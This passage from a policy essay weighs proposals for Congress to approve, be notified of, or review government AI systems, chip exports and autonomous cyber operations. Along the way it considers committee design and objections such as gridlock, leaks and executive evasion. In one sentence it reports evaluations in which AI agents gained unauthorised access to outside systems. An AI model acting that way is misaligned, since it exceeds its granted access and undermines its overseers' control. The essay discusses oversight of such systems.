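The default matters here for the same reason as in the 1992 law on nuclear tests. The next Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a Republican president wants to deploy an AI system, every Democrat opposes it, and all senators vote. If the law lets the system go ahead unless Congress objects, opponents need 67 Senate votes to override a veto, so they must win over 11 Republicans. If the law requires approval, supporters need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so they must win over 16 Democrats.

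The arms sales law may still affect sales despite the 300 failed resolutions. Khawam explains that most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice, when the State Department tells the committees in confidence about a planned sale. If a committee's chair or senior opposition member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. But the objection has no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration gave formal notice of $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite such an objection. Khawam doubts that similar cooperation would develop under the chip bill, because Congress would be using the bill to constrain an administration that opposes its purpose.

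Notice can be useful even without a veto. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026. Under the bill, committees would have heard about such licences before the department granted them.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders in both chambers had agreed by early December to include the chip bill in that year's defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Khawam would rather let Congress review these sales too, since a ban can long outlast the reasons for it. O'Keefe's plan reduces this problem by letting Congress exempt individual systems, but each exemption still needs enough votes to pass.

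Malik and colleagues propose a less demanding rule. The government would have to notify a security-cleared committee within 72 hours after authorising an offensive cyber system that can act without a person approving each attack. The notice would identify the intended targets and foreseeable harm to others, and confirm that officials had reviewed whether the attack was proportionate, but it would not include the underlying evidence. The committee could question the reviewers in private, on the theory that it is much easier to write a false statement than to give consistent false testimony. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this theory in such a setting.

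To protect current operations, they would adapt a Canadian rule that lets a minister block a committee's review of an operation while it is under way. The minister must give the committee reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. A committee entitled to those reasons would at least know that the operation existed, but it could not refuse the operation, and a fast cyberattack could be over before the committee was notified.

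| Proposal | What it covers | When the legislature acts or hears | If members do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's approvals | AI in listed government functions | Before each deployment | The government cannot use the system |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | A single national AGI project | When it creates the board | The board has no legal authority |
| AI OVERWATCH, January version | Exports of some AI chips | At least 30 days before a licence | The department can grant the licence |
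| Malik and colleagues' notice | Offensive cyber systems that act on their own | Within 72 hours after authorisation | The operation can continue |

### A committee for AI

Someone in Congress would have to read all these submissions. Responsibility for AI is now spread across committees on national security, energy, biotechnology, financial markets and several other subjects. In September 2026 Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a Senate select committee to coordinate the work (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He cited the July evaluations in which AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and said that Congress lacked the expertise to keep up.

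Senator Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers. He would leave urgent bills to the existing committees while the joint one developed proposals that cut across their subjects (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also supports a joint committee, mainly because of the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

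These committees would develop policy, but they would not approve programmes unless Congress also passed a law like O'Keefe's. If it did, a joint committee could examine each submission once for both chambers and build up experience. It could also become too attached to the programme it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Congress could reduce that risk by letting other committees read the submissions and use CAIRO's experts, and by leaving the decision to a vote of both chambers.

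A select panel on AI faces opposition in both parties. Lau and colleagues report that some of the Democrats due to lead House committees in January were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the commerce committee, said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense". Baird proposes starting with a temporary commission of private experts and members of both parties, like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. Such a commission could help design an approval law, but because it is temporary it could not examine systems year after year.

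### Objections

Even some members doubt that Congress is competent to do this. At a House roundtable in April 2026, the discussion moved from chatbots to pornographic deepfakes to the war in Iran, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to set sensible limits, saying "I don't have faith in this institution". O'Keefe thinks doubt about Congress's competence may be the most compelling objection to his plan. He replies that letting AI transform the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. That explains why Congress is needed, but not why it would do the job well. A better answer is that, under his design, members would judge one system at a time with expert help. They don't need to understand how engineers trained a system to ask who repeated its tests and who could shut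 it down.

Gridlock could stop the plan before it starts. In September, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported little sign that Congress would pass the first federal law on AI models, and a president could veto a ban on his own government's systems. If the ban became law, gridlock would block new systems, including useful ones. Congress could guarantee each submission a vote within 90 days, with no filibuster, and still refuse any system that failed to win a majority. A minority could then not block a system that most members wanted, but a president whose party controlled both chambers would win approval more easily.

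A government may also need an AI system faster than its legislature can approve it. The arms sales law lets the president skip the review by declaring an emergency. When the Trump administration used this power for sales to Saudi Arabia in 2019, members of both parties threatened to abolish it. An emergency permission for AI could instead expire after 30 days unless Congress renewed it.

President Trump regards AI as critical to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and his supporters could argue that reviews would help China. This objection is weak for most of O'Keefe's list, since China gains little if American prosecutors adopt AI a few months later, but it is much stronger for military systems and frontier models. If a project stopped work for two months at each of three reviews in a year, then on the four-month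 trend a rival that started level and never stopped would end the year with AI that could handle tasks nearly three times as long as the project's AI could. Letting development continue during reviews would prevent most of that gap, but it would also remove some of the protection against accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that the United States should try to stay ahead of autocratic states, but she argues that it must be able to give up the race if it cannot control what it is building, because an uncontrolled system would be dangerous whoever built it.

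Leaks are a danger when a submission describes how a system finds spies or breaks into networks. The cleared staff and secure computers that O'Keefe proposes would help, as would the short notices that Malik and colleagues propose. Congress could also publish the limits on a system while keeping its methods secret. For example, a published rule against searching citizens' records without a warrant would not reveal how the search works, and it would avoid the confusion that the secret exemption for Total Information Awareness caused.

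The hardest objection to answer is that the executive could evade the law. Malik and colleagues concede that if their notice depended on an internal finding about a system, officials could avoid it by never making the finding. They would therefore tie the duty to notify to the authorisation, which must happen before anyone can use the system. Under O'Keefe's law, a department might describe a deployment as a test or a general system as a narrow one. His criminal penalties would depend on prosecutors who work for the president, and the president could pardon the officials.

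Companies would have more reason to be careful, because a later administration might prosecute them and they could lose other customers. Congress could also forbid payment for any covered system it had not approved, and cut off money when a required report was late, as it threatened to do with Total Information Awareness in 2003. Auditors could then look for unapproved systems in a department's contracts and computing bills, without having to find the software itself.
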